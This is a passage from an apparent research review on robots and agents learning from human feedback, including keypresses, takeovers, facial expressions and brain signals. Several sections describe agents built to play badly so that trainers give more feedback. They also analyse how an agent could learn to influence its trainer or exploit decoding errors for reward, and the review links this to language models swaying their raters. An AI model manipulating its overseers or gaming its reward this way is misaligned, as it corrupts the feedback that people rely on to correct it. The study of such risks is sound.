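Few recent robot studies report the comparison that matters most here, between an agent with human feedback and the same agent with sparse reward alone. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports it for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles, with decoded brain responses turned into a frequent reward. The arm did significantly better with this feedback than with sparse reward alone, and about as well as with a detailed programmed reward. In the mazes, agents taught by GUIDE's best trainers also came close to the performance of agents with a detailed programmed reward. Both results come from simulations, where someone could write such a reward.

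On real robots, people often take over the controls instead of rating the robot's moves. The person decides when to take over, whereas in control sharing a random draw decides when the trainer's model acts. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each takeover as a sign that the person preferred their own action to the robot's. In three tasks on a Franka robot arm with sparse reward, it improved learning efficiency and reduced the need for intervention. *MILE* (2025) models when people choose to step in. Ten participants each watched a robot three times and then supervised five runs, taking over whenever they liked. Most rated the retrained robot's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. Like a demonstration, a takeover conveys more information than a key press but requires someone who can control the robot.

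Other researchers have replaced the trainer with a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rate recorded attempts by a real robot arm at three tasks, such as opening a drawer. It trained a reward model on these ratings, then used the model's rewards to train the robot from the recordings. People still had to demonstrate each task 50 times by remote control. Unlike GUIDE's stand-in, Gemini had not learned any one trainer's standards.

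Machine ratings can be as hard to interpret as a person's key presses. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single score shows neither which progress deserves credit nor when it happened. They had a vision-language model identify the furthest stage a robot reached in each attempt and when it first got there. In five simulated surgical tasks, this gave an average success rate of 75.2%, against 52.1% for a reward computed by matching images to text. The advantage remained when they changed only the form of the feedback. Their results cannot be compared directly with GUIDE's because the tasks and baselines differ, but they suggest that a model standing in for a human trainer could do more than reproduce the trainer's scores.

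### When the two signals disagree

In Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL, only the environment reward defines the task, and the trainer provides guidance. This makes sense in mountain car, where the goal is to reach the top as quickly as possible and a trainer with low standards would otherwise hold the agent back.

Fading out the trainer's feedback makes less sense when the programmed reward leaves something out. In one of *OHP-RL*'s tasks, a robot has to press a bell from above. If the reward counts only whether the bell was pressed, a robot that swipes at it from the side gets the same reward. The trainer's objection is then the only sign that anything is wrong, and a fading schedule would eventually remove it.

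A trainer can have a lasting veto over dangerous actions. A 2019 survey of human guidance by Zhang and colleagues describes a method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocks catastrophic actions while the agent learns from its environment. A classifier trained on these decisions can then continue the blocking after the person has left. The survey compares this to TAMER+RL without positive feedback. The agent cannot collect vetoes as reward, so they do not create positive circuits. If the classifier blocks a harmless action, however, the agent has no chance to show that it was safe.

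Sridharan's extension of TAMER+RL, as described by Knox and Stone, gives the trainer's model more weight the more its choices agree with those of the agent's own values. This protects the agent from a poor trainer, but early in learning the agent's values are also poor, so a good trainer would often disagree with them.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that influencing action choice works best only when the trainer makes few mistakes and has enough influence. Their agent therefore switches between the four methods in the table. It uses one method per episode, then moves its rating of each method towards the episode's total environment reward, with larger changes for methods that would probably have chosen the same actions. It uses higher-rated methods more often. Yu and colleagues report that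 this worked with simulated and real trainers on a small Pac-Man board and in cart pole.

Testing the approach with people was slow because one run on the Pac-Man board took an hour and a half on average. It also has the same weakness as fading, since environment reward determines which method wins. If a trainer objects to how the robot presses the bell, a method that ignores her may score higher because it reaches the bell sooner.

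## How trainer and agent change each other during training

The agent adjusts its policy to the trainer's signals, and she adjusts those signals to what she sees the agent do. A trainer whose robot keeps swiping at the bell may punish it harder, or lose patience and stop responding. Either way, the robot's behaviour has changed the feedback it will learn from next. Signs of trainers adjusting have already appeared: Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, people judged the same step by a virtual dog differently after different histories, and maze trainers punished far-sighted robots more than myopic ones. To find out what causes such changes, researchers have to deliberately vary the agent's behaviour or the trainer's beliefs about it.

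### Teaching and critiquing

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which students at the University of Texas at Austin trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The students judged each placement of a piece by pressing one key to reward it or another to punish it. They could press a key repeatedly to strengthen the signal, up to a maximum of 4 for either reward or punishment.

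In the first experiment, 27 people knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. In a Bayesian analysis with standard settings, the odds that knowing about the teaching role made no difference were more than four to one for both measures. The researchers had mainly expected people who knew they were teaching to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which might have left it with too little. In that case, designers would have gotten better agents by deceiving people about their role.

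Both groups gave a lot of feedback, perhaps because the instructions told them to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. For the second experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to reward or punish when they felt it was necessary, and trainers of the same kind of agent then gave less feedback. Changing one sentence of the instructions therefore had a larger visible effect on feedback than people's belief that they were teaching.

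### Playing badly to get more feedback

The second experiment made some agents react to the trainer's silence. The software kept two running totals, a and b, and updated them after every piece:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if she did not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The ratio a/b estimates how often the trainer has recently responded. It is 1 if she has responded to every piece for a while. It drops to 0.2 if she misses one piece and to 0.04 if she also misses the next. A single new signal then brings it back to about 0.81.

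As the ratio fell, the agent became more likely to choose a placement that its own reward model ranked low, sometimes the worst one available. Knox and colleagues call this misbehaviour. In their experiment, 30 people (the reactive group) trained an agent that misbehaved in response to their silence, and 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent. Another 30 trained an agent that misbehaved according to the feedback record of a matched trainer from the reactive group, so it also played badly, but at moments unrelated to what its own trainer did. Comparing the two groups of 30 shows whether it matters that misbehaviour follows the trainer's silence.

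Across all trainers, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned better than both the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the matched ones (p = 0.024). Knox and colleagues periodically paused each agent's learning and had it play 20 games using only the placements it ranked highest, so the gap reflects what the agents had learned and not the bad moves some were programmed to make.

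Misbehaviour seemed more effective at drawing feedback among trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines a game. One reason to look at them separately is that an agent whose best move is already poor can hardly appear to play worse. In this subset, people with reactive agents gave the most feedback, though their lead over people with ordinary agents was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). But the subset kept 16 of the 19 people with ordinary agents and only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because excluding one trainer also excluded the trainer matched with her. The groups were no longer randomly assigned, so the researchers' claim to have established a causal link between misbehaviour and teacher attention is too strong.

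The misbehaving agents may have learned less because their trainers became frustrated and judged moves less carefully. Or the extra feedback may have taught the agents to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when good play depends on telling apart the best few. Fitting a simple model to many bad moves could also make it less accurate about good ones. Knox and colleagues propose relabelling every recorded placement with one fixed scoring rule and training the agents again. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the choice of moves would be enough to explain the gap; if they didn't, the trainers' judgements would be the likelier cause.

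### Displays of performance and uncertainty

An agent can also affect its trainer by showing her more about its progress. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues placed a bar chart above the Tetris board for some trainers. The chart showed 16 trainers how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and showed 19 others how uncertain the agent was about each placement. Another 16 trainers had no chart. All of them were volunteers who trained over the internet as often as they liked for a week. Every agent had the same learning algorithm, which did not use the charted numbers, so the charts could affect an agent only through its trainer.

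| Chart | Training steps, compared with no chart | Feedback, compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 565% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 274% more | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts led to significantly more feedback. The differences in final play were large but not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), because results varied greatly within each group. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the performance chart helps learning and the uncertainty chart harms it.

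The percentages also imply that the charts changed how much feedback people gave per training step. The group with the performance chart gave about 40% as much as the group without a chart, while the group with the uncertainty chart gave about 130% as much. The group with the performance chart also kept the agent playing for much longer.

How the software calculated uncertainty helps explain the difference. The software measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback, and weighted these distances by 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. Suppose the distances are 2, 4 and 6. The bar is then at 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. If the trainer presses a key, the current board becomes the nearest one, at distance 0, and the bar falls to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. It falls by the same amount whether she rewards or punishes, and whether or not she is right, so a trainer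 who wanted to shrink the bars could press either key at random.

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, looked for signs of this in the same data. After about 300 steps, while the agents were still improving, people with the uncertainty chart began giving feedback on a wider variety of boards, including many with tall stacks in the middle. Within this group, people who gave feedback on a narrower range of boards had better agents. Li and colleagues sum up the pattern with the management maxim "you get what you measure", because people worked on whichever measure they were shown, score or uncertainty.

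The uncertainty chart actually showed how much of the game the trainer had already commented on, a measure the researchers chose because they expected it to bring in the most feedback. Their finding therefore does not show that agents should hide their uncertainty. With a chart of how often the agent was likely to be wrong, trainers might have given feedback at more useful moments.

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, tested a more competitive version of the performance chart by running the game on Facebook with 85 people. Some saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of friends and strangers, and some of these were also notified about their ranking when away from the game. Trainers with the leaderboard trained longer, gave feedback on more steps and ended up with better agents. In the 2014 paper, notifications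 added training time without improving the agents further. However, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017), in *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, also describing a study of 85 people, report that notifications did improve learning. Both papers report that the leaderboard helped, but the effect of notifications depends on the analysis.

### Slowing down when unsure

In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had a virtual dog show uncertainty by moving more slowly. The dog carried out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" in a simulated house, and used SABL to infer from reward, punishment and silence which task the trainer meant. It moved every 0.5 seconds when it was sure of its next step, and took up to 2 seconds when it was unsure.

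The software calculated the dog's uncertainty as the entropy H of its next action:

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

where P(a) is the probability that action a is the right one. It turned H into a time per step with an S-shaped curve:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

If two directions are equally likely to be right, H is 0.69 and the dog takes about 1.8 seconds. If one has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, H is 0.20 and the dog takes about 0.57 seconds. The dog moves quickly when it is sure of its next step, even if it is unsure of its task. In a long corridor, for example, every task it is considering may require it to walk to the far end.

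Sixty workers on Mechanical Turk each trained two dogs in three houses. The dog with variable speed needed significantly fewer actions than the dog that always moved fast, and not significantly more time. It needed less time than the dog that always moved slowly, and about the same number of actions. Trainers were about equally successful with all three dogs. The fast dog finished sooner than the variable-speed dog in two of the three houses, although Peng and colleagues write that the variable-speed dog "dominates" the others.

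Trainers responded to a larger share of the dog's slow steps than of its fast ones. This alone does not prove that slowness leads trainers to give more feedback, because the dog moved slowly when it was unsure, and it was most often unsure early in training, when people tend to give more feedback anyway. A preliminary study gives more direct evidence. Each dog in that study moved at a constant speed, and the slower dogs received more explicit feedback and learned in fewer actions.

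People may have responded to the slow steps because they took them as a sign of doubt, or because they had more time. In one condition, Peng and colleagues told trainers that the dog's speed depended on its confidence. These trainers gave more explicit feedback than those who had to guess, but their dogs did not learn noticeably faster or more accurately. The extra time may therefore account for most of the practical benefit. One participant said it was less stressful when the dog slowed down.

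Still, of the 87% of people who expressed a preference, nearly three quarters preferred a dog with constant speed to one with variable speed, because they found it easier to predict or control. A designer who wants trainers to come back might therefore not choose the variable-speed dog, even though it would be the better choice if only learning mattered.

### Four reasons for giving less feedback

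Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (2016), summarize earlier research as showing that people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. A trainer may give less because she is tired, or because she is satisfied and sees nothing worth mentioning. She may be deliberately tapering her praise, as animal trainers do, so that the agent learns to manage without it. Or she may have given up because her feedback does not seem to work.

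An agent should respond differently in each case. Silence from a satisfied trainer supports the agent's current policy, while silence from one who has given up may mean that the policy is bad. The feedback log looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to change something and see whether the feedback recovers. The table shows what one would expect if there were only one cause.

| Cause of the decline | If the agent starts making new mistakes | If the trainer takes a rest | If people think they are judging a recording |
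|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Feedback stays low | Feedback recovers | It declines anyway |
| Satisfaction | Feedback recovers | Feedback stays low | It declines anyway |
| Deliberate tapering | Feedback recovers | Feedback stays low | It does not decline |
| Giving up | Feedback stays low | Feedback stays low | It does not decline |

The last column works because someone who thinks she is watching a recording doesn't expect to influence the agent, so she has no reason to taper her feedback to make it independent, or to give up when it doesn't respond. Knox's critique experiment used this manipulation and found no difference between the groups, which is evidence against tapering and giving up as major causes of declining feedback during its 720 steps. But the instructions encouraged constant feedback, so there may have been little decline to explain, and students in a laboratory cannot drift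 away as easily as volunteers at home.

The causes are harder to separate in Li's study of charts. Feedback fell much more slowly among people who saw the uncertainty chart than among people without a chart, even though they trained for longer. Exhaustion alone therefore cannot explain why the group without a chart stopped so early. Those trainers may have been satisfied, bored, or convinced that the agent would not improve, and the chart gave people a reason to continue in any of these cases.

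The reactive Tetris agent comes close to the test in the first column, because it made new mistakes when feedback dropped. But it did so after a single piece without feedback, too soon to tell whether feedback had declined for good. A better test would let the agent play well until feedback had been low for some time, then introduce mistakes for half the trainers, chosen at random. Offering a rest to half of each group would distinguish fatigue from giving up.

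### Inattentive and inconsistent trainers

Researchers usually exclude inattentive trainers. Knox and colleagues removed people who hardly responded, and Peng and colleagues excluded the 11.3% of participants who failed a check of whether they understood the interface. An agent in someone's home cannot choose its trainer, so it would have to estimate the trainer's attention while it learns.

The ratio a/b in the Tetris experiment is a crude estimate of this kind. It doesn't distinguish a satisfied trainer from an absent one, so the agent abandons good play to regain her attention. A better estimate would use evidence of attention other than the feedback itself. On Facebook, Li and colleagues counted how often trainers moved the mouse over the leaderboard's tabs. The count correlated strongly with the agents' final performance, both with notifications (r = 0.67) and without (r = 0.72). Keen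 trainers probably both checked the leaderboard and trained more carefully, so the correlation does not show that looking at it helped. But mouse movement can show that a trainer is at the screen when she is giving no feedback, which a/b cannot. The researchers used it only for analysis, not to train the agents.

A trainer's reliability is as hard to estimate as her attention when her standards change. She might reward a mediocre move ten times, then punish it ten times once the agent can do better. A method that estimates her consistency from how often her signals on the same move agree would classify her feedback as random. To avoid this, it would have to account for when she gave each signal and how the agent was behaving at the time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say researchers still need to find out which ways of using feedback are least sensitive to its quality.

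The trainer's personality may also matter. Among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they were more eager to help when the agent seemed confused. Li and colleagues tested many such correlations in small groups, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Why recorded and simulated feedback can mislead

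If the agent's behaviour shapes the trainer's feedback, a log of that feedback depends partly on which agent was being trained. A second algorithm trained on the same log learns from responses to actions it might never have taken, and it gets no feedback on its own mistakes. The log can still be used to test how the algorithm handles a given set of signals, but not how well it would learn from a live trainer.

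Programs that stand in for trainers have a similar limit, as a test by Li and colleagues clearly shows. They tested whether distraction could explain the poor results with the uncertainty chart. They took the logs of people who had trained without a chart, added a random reward or punishment with probability ε on steps where these people had given no feedback, and trained new agents on the altered logs. With ε = 0.25, the agents' final play and average uncertainty came very close to those of agents whose trainers had used the chart.

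A value of 0.25 matched the real trainers only for the first 400 steps. After that, they reduced the agent's uncertainty much further and 0.5 fitted better, probably because people pressed keys more freely once the agent had stopped improving. Someone comparing only final scores would have missed this change and accepted a simulated trainer whose behaviour stayed the same throughout.

Some simulated trainers respond to the agent, such as the program that gave COACH its improvement feedback, but that program did not simulate a trainer getting tired or giving up.

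In experiments with people, showing everyone the same scripted dog ensures that differences in feedback come from the trainers or their instructions, but the dog cannot learn from that feedback. If each person instead trains a live learner, her early feedback affects what she sees later, which makes it hard to separate her teaching from the agent's response to it. Matched agents like those in the Tetris experiment are a useful compromise, because they still learn and break only one link in the feedback loop. Recent studies have seldom used such controls. For example, neither GUIDE's user study nor the one in *MILE* isolates how the agent's behaviour changed its trainer.

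### When influencing the trainer pays

Reinforcement learning usually divides actions into those that exploit what the agent knows and those that explore. Knox and colleagues point out that a live trainer adds another reason to act, since an agent can choose a move for its effect on the trainer. Their misbehaving agents did this because programmers had written a rule that made them play badly when trainers went silent. The agents would have followed that rule even if every trainer had left. Peng's dog also slowed down according to a fixed formula. Designers can inspect such rules, tell trainers about them and remove them if they do harm.

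An agent could learn to influence its trainer if its objective rewarded it for doing so. Suppose a designer gives an agent +1 for every signal it receives from the trainer, reasoning that each is a useful training example. If a satisfied trainer responds to 30% of good moves and 80% of bad ones, the agent earns more by playing badly.

Counting punishments as negative does not fully solve the problem. A trainer might stay silent while the robot does well, give −1 when it slips and +2 when it recovers. A robot that always does well then earns nothing, while one that alternates between slipping and recovering earns −1 + 2γ per cycle, discounted to the start of the cycle, which is positive for any γ above 0.5. This is also a positive circuit, but it runs through the trainer's expectations rather than the squares of the maze.

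A TAMER agent would not choose this cycle, because the slip immediately lowers its reward by 1. A far-sighted agent could learn the cycle if its description of the situation included how well it had recently behaved. The Tetris and dog experiments show that an agent's behaviour can affect its trainer, but they did not test such an agent, so they don't show that agents discover this on their own. Language models trained on human approval raise the same concern, since what they write can influence the people who rate them.

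Knox and colleagues advise against having an agent elicit feedback whenever it can, because giving feedback takes up the trainer's time. They suggest that the agent might do so only when it lacks confidence in its decisions. This requires a measure of confidence that the agent can't control. An agent that was rewarded for getting attention and could set its own speed might learn to hesitate even when it was certain of its next step.

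## Reading feedback from faces, gestures and brain signals

Trainers who have stopped pressing keys may still be watching the agent. They smile, frown or shake their heads, and their brains respond when the agent makes a mistake. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback, and a camera or electrodes can record them. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* uses a separate term, intrinsic feedback, for brain signals and other biological signals. An agent that could use such reactions would not depend on the trainer's willingness to press keys, and people who cannot move or speak could train it too.

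Unlike a keypress, a frown doesn't come with a reward value, so the software first needs a *decoder*, a program that estimates reward from a recording of the person. Researchers train decoders by supervised learning, which requires labeled recordings. If the labels are keypresses or a game's score, the decoder learns to predict those, which may not match what the person thought of the agent's move.

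### Faces in a museum

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used keypresses as labels. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, they filmed 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 as each trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and up to four relatives or friends trained their own agents in the same room. After exclusions, 498 people remained.

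Li and colleagues told some visitors that their facial expressions would train the agent along with their keypresses. Some also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the others in the room. Only the keypresses actually trained the agents, because decoding faces live in a museum was too difficult.

Afterwards, a neural network learned to tell from a two-second clip of the trainer's face whether she had pressed the reward key or the punishment key midway through the clip. The researchers tested it only on people whose clips were not in its training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

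| Told that expressions count | Leaderboard | People | Decoder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 109 | 66% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70% |
| No | Yes | 135 | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 154 | 78% |

People exaggerated their expressions, mostly around the mouth, when they thought their expressions counted. Competition made almost the whole face more active and raised accuracy more than the instruction did, even though nobody had asked that group to show any expressions.

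To test whether an agent could learn from the decoder, Li and colleagues replaced each recorded keypress with the decoder's guess and trained new agents on the altered logs. In three of the four groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents given random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, the agents reached a score of about 10, against about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every keypress.

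As in other tests on recorded logs, these agents got no feedback on their own mistakes. The decoder's task was also easier than it would be in use, because it processed only moments when the trainer had pressed a key and never had to distinguish smiles about the agent from unrelated ones. The study therefore doesn't show whether a camera can provide the feedback once the trainer stops pressing keys.

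Even a perfect decoder of this kind would lose the strength of the feedback. Partway through training, many trainers moved on from teaching agents to run to the right and tried to teach harder behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, and the agents' scores fell. Agents that learned from the original feedback, which varied in strength, later recovered, but those that received only its sign did not.

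### Reactions from people who are not teaching

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sought reactions from people who, unlike Li's visitors, did not know they were training something. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid. It earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up and cost them $1 for each roadblock and $5 for each parked car it hit. The researchers told them only that their reactions would be recorded for research. The taxi switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so people had plenty to react to.

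The payments served as labels, on the assumption that someone who has just lost $5 is displeased. In the EMPATHIC method, a decoder can learn to predict any statistic derived from a known reward function, such as the reward itself, whether an action was the best one, or the action's advantage. Here it predicted which of the three rewards had just occurred. It used the movements of the person's facial muscles and head, without any information about the taxi, so it could in principle work for another task.

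Six of the researchers first tried the decoder's task themselves. They watched the recorded faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and tried to rank the three object types by reward. Their score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for the reverse order. They averaged 0.21. Only the best of them, at 0.57, did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests, so the faces did contain information about reward, but most of the researchers could not read it reliably.

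Smiles were among the most common reactions but were not strongly linked to gains or losses. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise. Nods and frowns were more informative and typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Some reactions started as much as 2.8 seconds before the event, presumably because people could see where the taxi was heading. Facial expressions hardly differed between a loss of $1 and a loss of $5.

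On new recordings of the same 17 people, the decoder ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Cui and colleagues then used it to train taxis live, one for each of ten new observers. Each taxi used Bayes' rule to weigh the six possible rankings of the three objects, and drove according to the most probable one. This lets weak evidence add up. Suppose the decoder gives a 60% chance that a person's reaction to picking up a passenger reflects a gain. Each such reaction multiplies the odds that passengers are good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ten of them raise even odds to about 58 to 1 if the reactions are independent. Nine of the ten taxis earned more than a random policy would, and seven ended with a ranking that leads to the best driving. Each person had only one short session, and Cui and colleagues call the test preliminary.

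Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm put cans, and sometimes the wrong objects, into a recycling bin. The robot followed fixed movements and did not learn during the task. Cui and colleagues used the decoder, trained only on the taxi task, to score how positive people looked throughout each movement sequence, and averaged the scores across people. The resulting ranking of eight sequences agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is good evidence that some of what the decoder had learned applies to another task, but the decoder had already been trained on these people's faces, and the result relied on pooling their reactions.

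### The brain's response to a mistake

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, the recording shows an *error-related potential*. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary, and its timing is more predictable than a frown's.

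The shape of the brain's response to a mistake is clear only in an average over many mistakes, because other brain activity and muscle movements add noise to each recording. But an agent needs feedback on one action at a time. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that software can detect the response in single recordings, though with some errors.

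The decoder normally has to be calibrated for each person. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), each participant watched about 350 movements of a cursor or robot arm, knowing where the target was. The device was programmed to move the wrong way 20% of the time, so each recording could be labelled "wrong" or "correct". The software took the signal from eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after each movement began, which gave 312 numbers. It kept the most informative ones, 36 on average, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two labels. Calibration took 25 minutes on average.

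A decoder of this kind might really be detecting eye movements, which also produce voltages on the scalp. Iturrate and colleagues tested whether theirs could distinguish leftward from rightward movements, or upward from downward ones, and it did no better than chance.

### Learning from decoded mistakes

After calibration, the device in Iturrate's study was no longer given the target and started with random moves. It received −1 for each move the decoder classified as a mistake and +1 for every other move. It learned from these rewards by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.4. Twelve people took part in all three experiments.

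| Device | Decoder accuracy | Targets reached in 100 moves | Targets reached by random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor on a line | 73.8% | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Simulated robot arm | 72.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Real robot arm | 74.3% | 12.8 | 2.3 |

Learning was fast partly because the problems were small, with nine positions for the cursor and 13 for the arms. Still, the arms learned about as well with targets that had not appeared in calibration, so the decoder had detected something more general than a response to particular movements.

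Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, had a robot learn which of three hand gestures meant left, right and forward. Seven people trained a simulated robot and seven trained a real one, and two of them did both. Those training the real robot chose which gesture to make. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on mistakes and on correct actions, was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real robot. The simulated robot made an average of 9.6 wrong moves out of 90, and the real one 4.9 out of 60.

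These error counts were low partly because Kim and colleagues showed the learning algorithm every gesture three times, with perfect simulated feedback, before each session. When they skipped this step for one person, learning was still stable. The decoder's accuracy on mistakes is also uncertain, because each person saw the real robot make only four to seven of them.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to reduce the time people spend watching. Five people watched recorded moves in simple grid games before the agent started training, so they never saw it learn. The software turned their decoded brain responses into an extra reward, which the agent combined with the game's own sparse reward. Xu and colleagues report that this made learning 2.25 times as fast and cut the number of judgements needed by 75.56%.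 A decoder calibrated on one game also worked on another without recalibration.

### When most error alarms are false

Accuracy figures can make a decoder look better than it is when mistakes are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 10% of them mistakes, and the decoder is right 80% of the time on both mistakes and correct steps. It flags 80 of the 100 mistakes, but also 180 of the 900 correct steps, so only about 31% of the 260 flagged steps are mistakes. This share falls as the agent improves, even if the decoder's accuracy stays the same.

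| Steps that are mistakes | True alarms per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

Kim's results with the real robot show the same effect. The figures for the seven people imply about 28 true alarms and 27 false ones, so roughly half the alarms were wrong despite a balanced accuracy of 90%.

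An agent can still learn from such a decoder if it averages over many signals. Let s be the share of mistakes the decoder detects and c the share of correct steps it labels as correct. With rewards of +1 and −1, a correct step receives 2c − 1 on average and a mistake receives 1 − 2s. The difference is 2(s + c − 1), which is positive whenever the balanced accuracy is above 50%. A myopic agent will therefore learn to prefer the correct step, and false alarms only slow its learning. Iturrate and colleagues likewise argue that a decoder only has to perform better than chance.

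For a far-sighted agent, the kind of decoding error matters too, because missed mistakes can create a positive circuit even when the person watching disapproves of every wrong step. Suppose a decoder gives +1 for steps it judges correct and −1 for those it judges mistaken, and it recognizes 90% of correct steps but only 60% of mistakes. A correct step then earns an average of +0.8 and a mistake −0.2, so stepping away from the target and back brings a net gain. If the episode ends at the target and γ is 0.9, an agent one step away earns 0.8 by finishing and about 2.74 by pacing forever. At Iturrate's γ of 0.4, pacing is worth only about 0.14.

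Averaging does not correct decoding errors that repeat. If a correct but unusual move startles the person every time, the decoder may report a mistake every time. Calibration could make this worse, because rare events produce their own brain response and mistakes were rare in these sessions (20% of movements in Iturrate's study and 11% in Kim's). In Iturrate's study, however, accuracy stayed about the same as mistakes went from common to rare, which suggests that the decoder was not simply detecting surprise.

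### Blood oxygenation and other recent work

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygenation. It responds more slowly than EEG, but locates brain activity more precisely and is less sensitive to some kinds of interference. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) mapped these signals to how well an agent was performing, as a step towards using them to train agents.

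Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain signals to guide reinforcement learning in simulation. The signals came from existing recordings of 21 people who had watched a robot arm move a cube, operated the arm by remote control, or done both. A decoder classified four-second stretches of signal by whether the robot's action was good or bad. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.67 to 0.72 with two categories and 0.47 to 0.50 with three.

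The decoded signal sped up the simulated robot's learning the most when it was added to the robot's Q-value targets. Using it to decide which past experiences to replay more often helped a little, and adding it to the reward hardly helped. Knox and Stone had also found a model of human reward more useful for guiding the choice of actions than as extra reward. The decoded signal helped most at the start of training and stopped helping once the robot's success rate passed 20%.

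When Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of the decoder's outputs at random, the gains shrank, so the improvement depended on those outputs. It is less clear that the outputs reflected the participants' opinions, because the labels came from comparing the robot's actions with those of a near-optimal program. The researchers acknowledge that the participants may have judged the actions differently. The study also did not have anyone train a robot live.

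Recent EEG studies have moved from grid worlds to robot arms. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* criticizes earlier systems for reducing each brain response to a yes or no and for needing calibration for each user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) instead passes the decoder's probability to the agent, so uncertain detections count for less than confident ones. Kim (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a pretrained decoder to help a seven-joint arm reach around obstacles. The arm learned faster, but its success rate was only sometimes higher than with sparse reward, depending on how much weight the brain signals received.

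### Stray reactions and differences between people

Most of these experiments removed distractions that would make reactions hard to interpret in everyday settings. Cui's observers sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch but the agent. Iturrate's participants could blink and move their eyes only during rest periods. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* reviewed 13 studies, all conducted in laboratories. Li and colleagues' museum experiment was closer to ordinary life, and they had to discard the videos of 31 people for reasons such as talking, covering their faces or chewing gum. In a home, a decoder would also have to work out whether a grimace was a reaction to the robot or to something else.

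Average accuracy also hides large differences between people. With Kim's real robot, balanced accuracy ranged from 73% to 98%, and the decoder caught only three of six mistakes for one of the two lowest scorers and four of seven for the other. In Iturrate's experiment with the simulated arm, decoding was no better than chance for one participant. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work less well for groups underrepresented in its training data, and suggest calibrating it to each person. That would lose some of the convenience that makes implicit feedback attractive.

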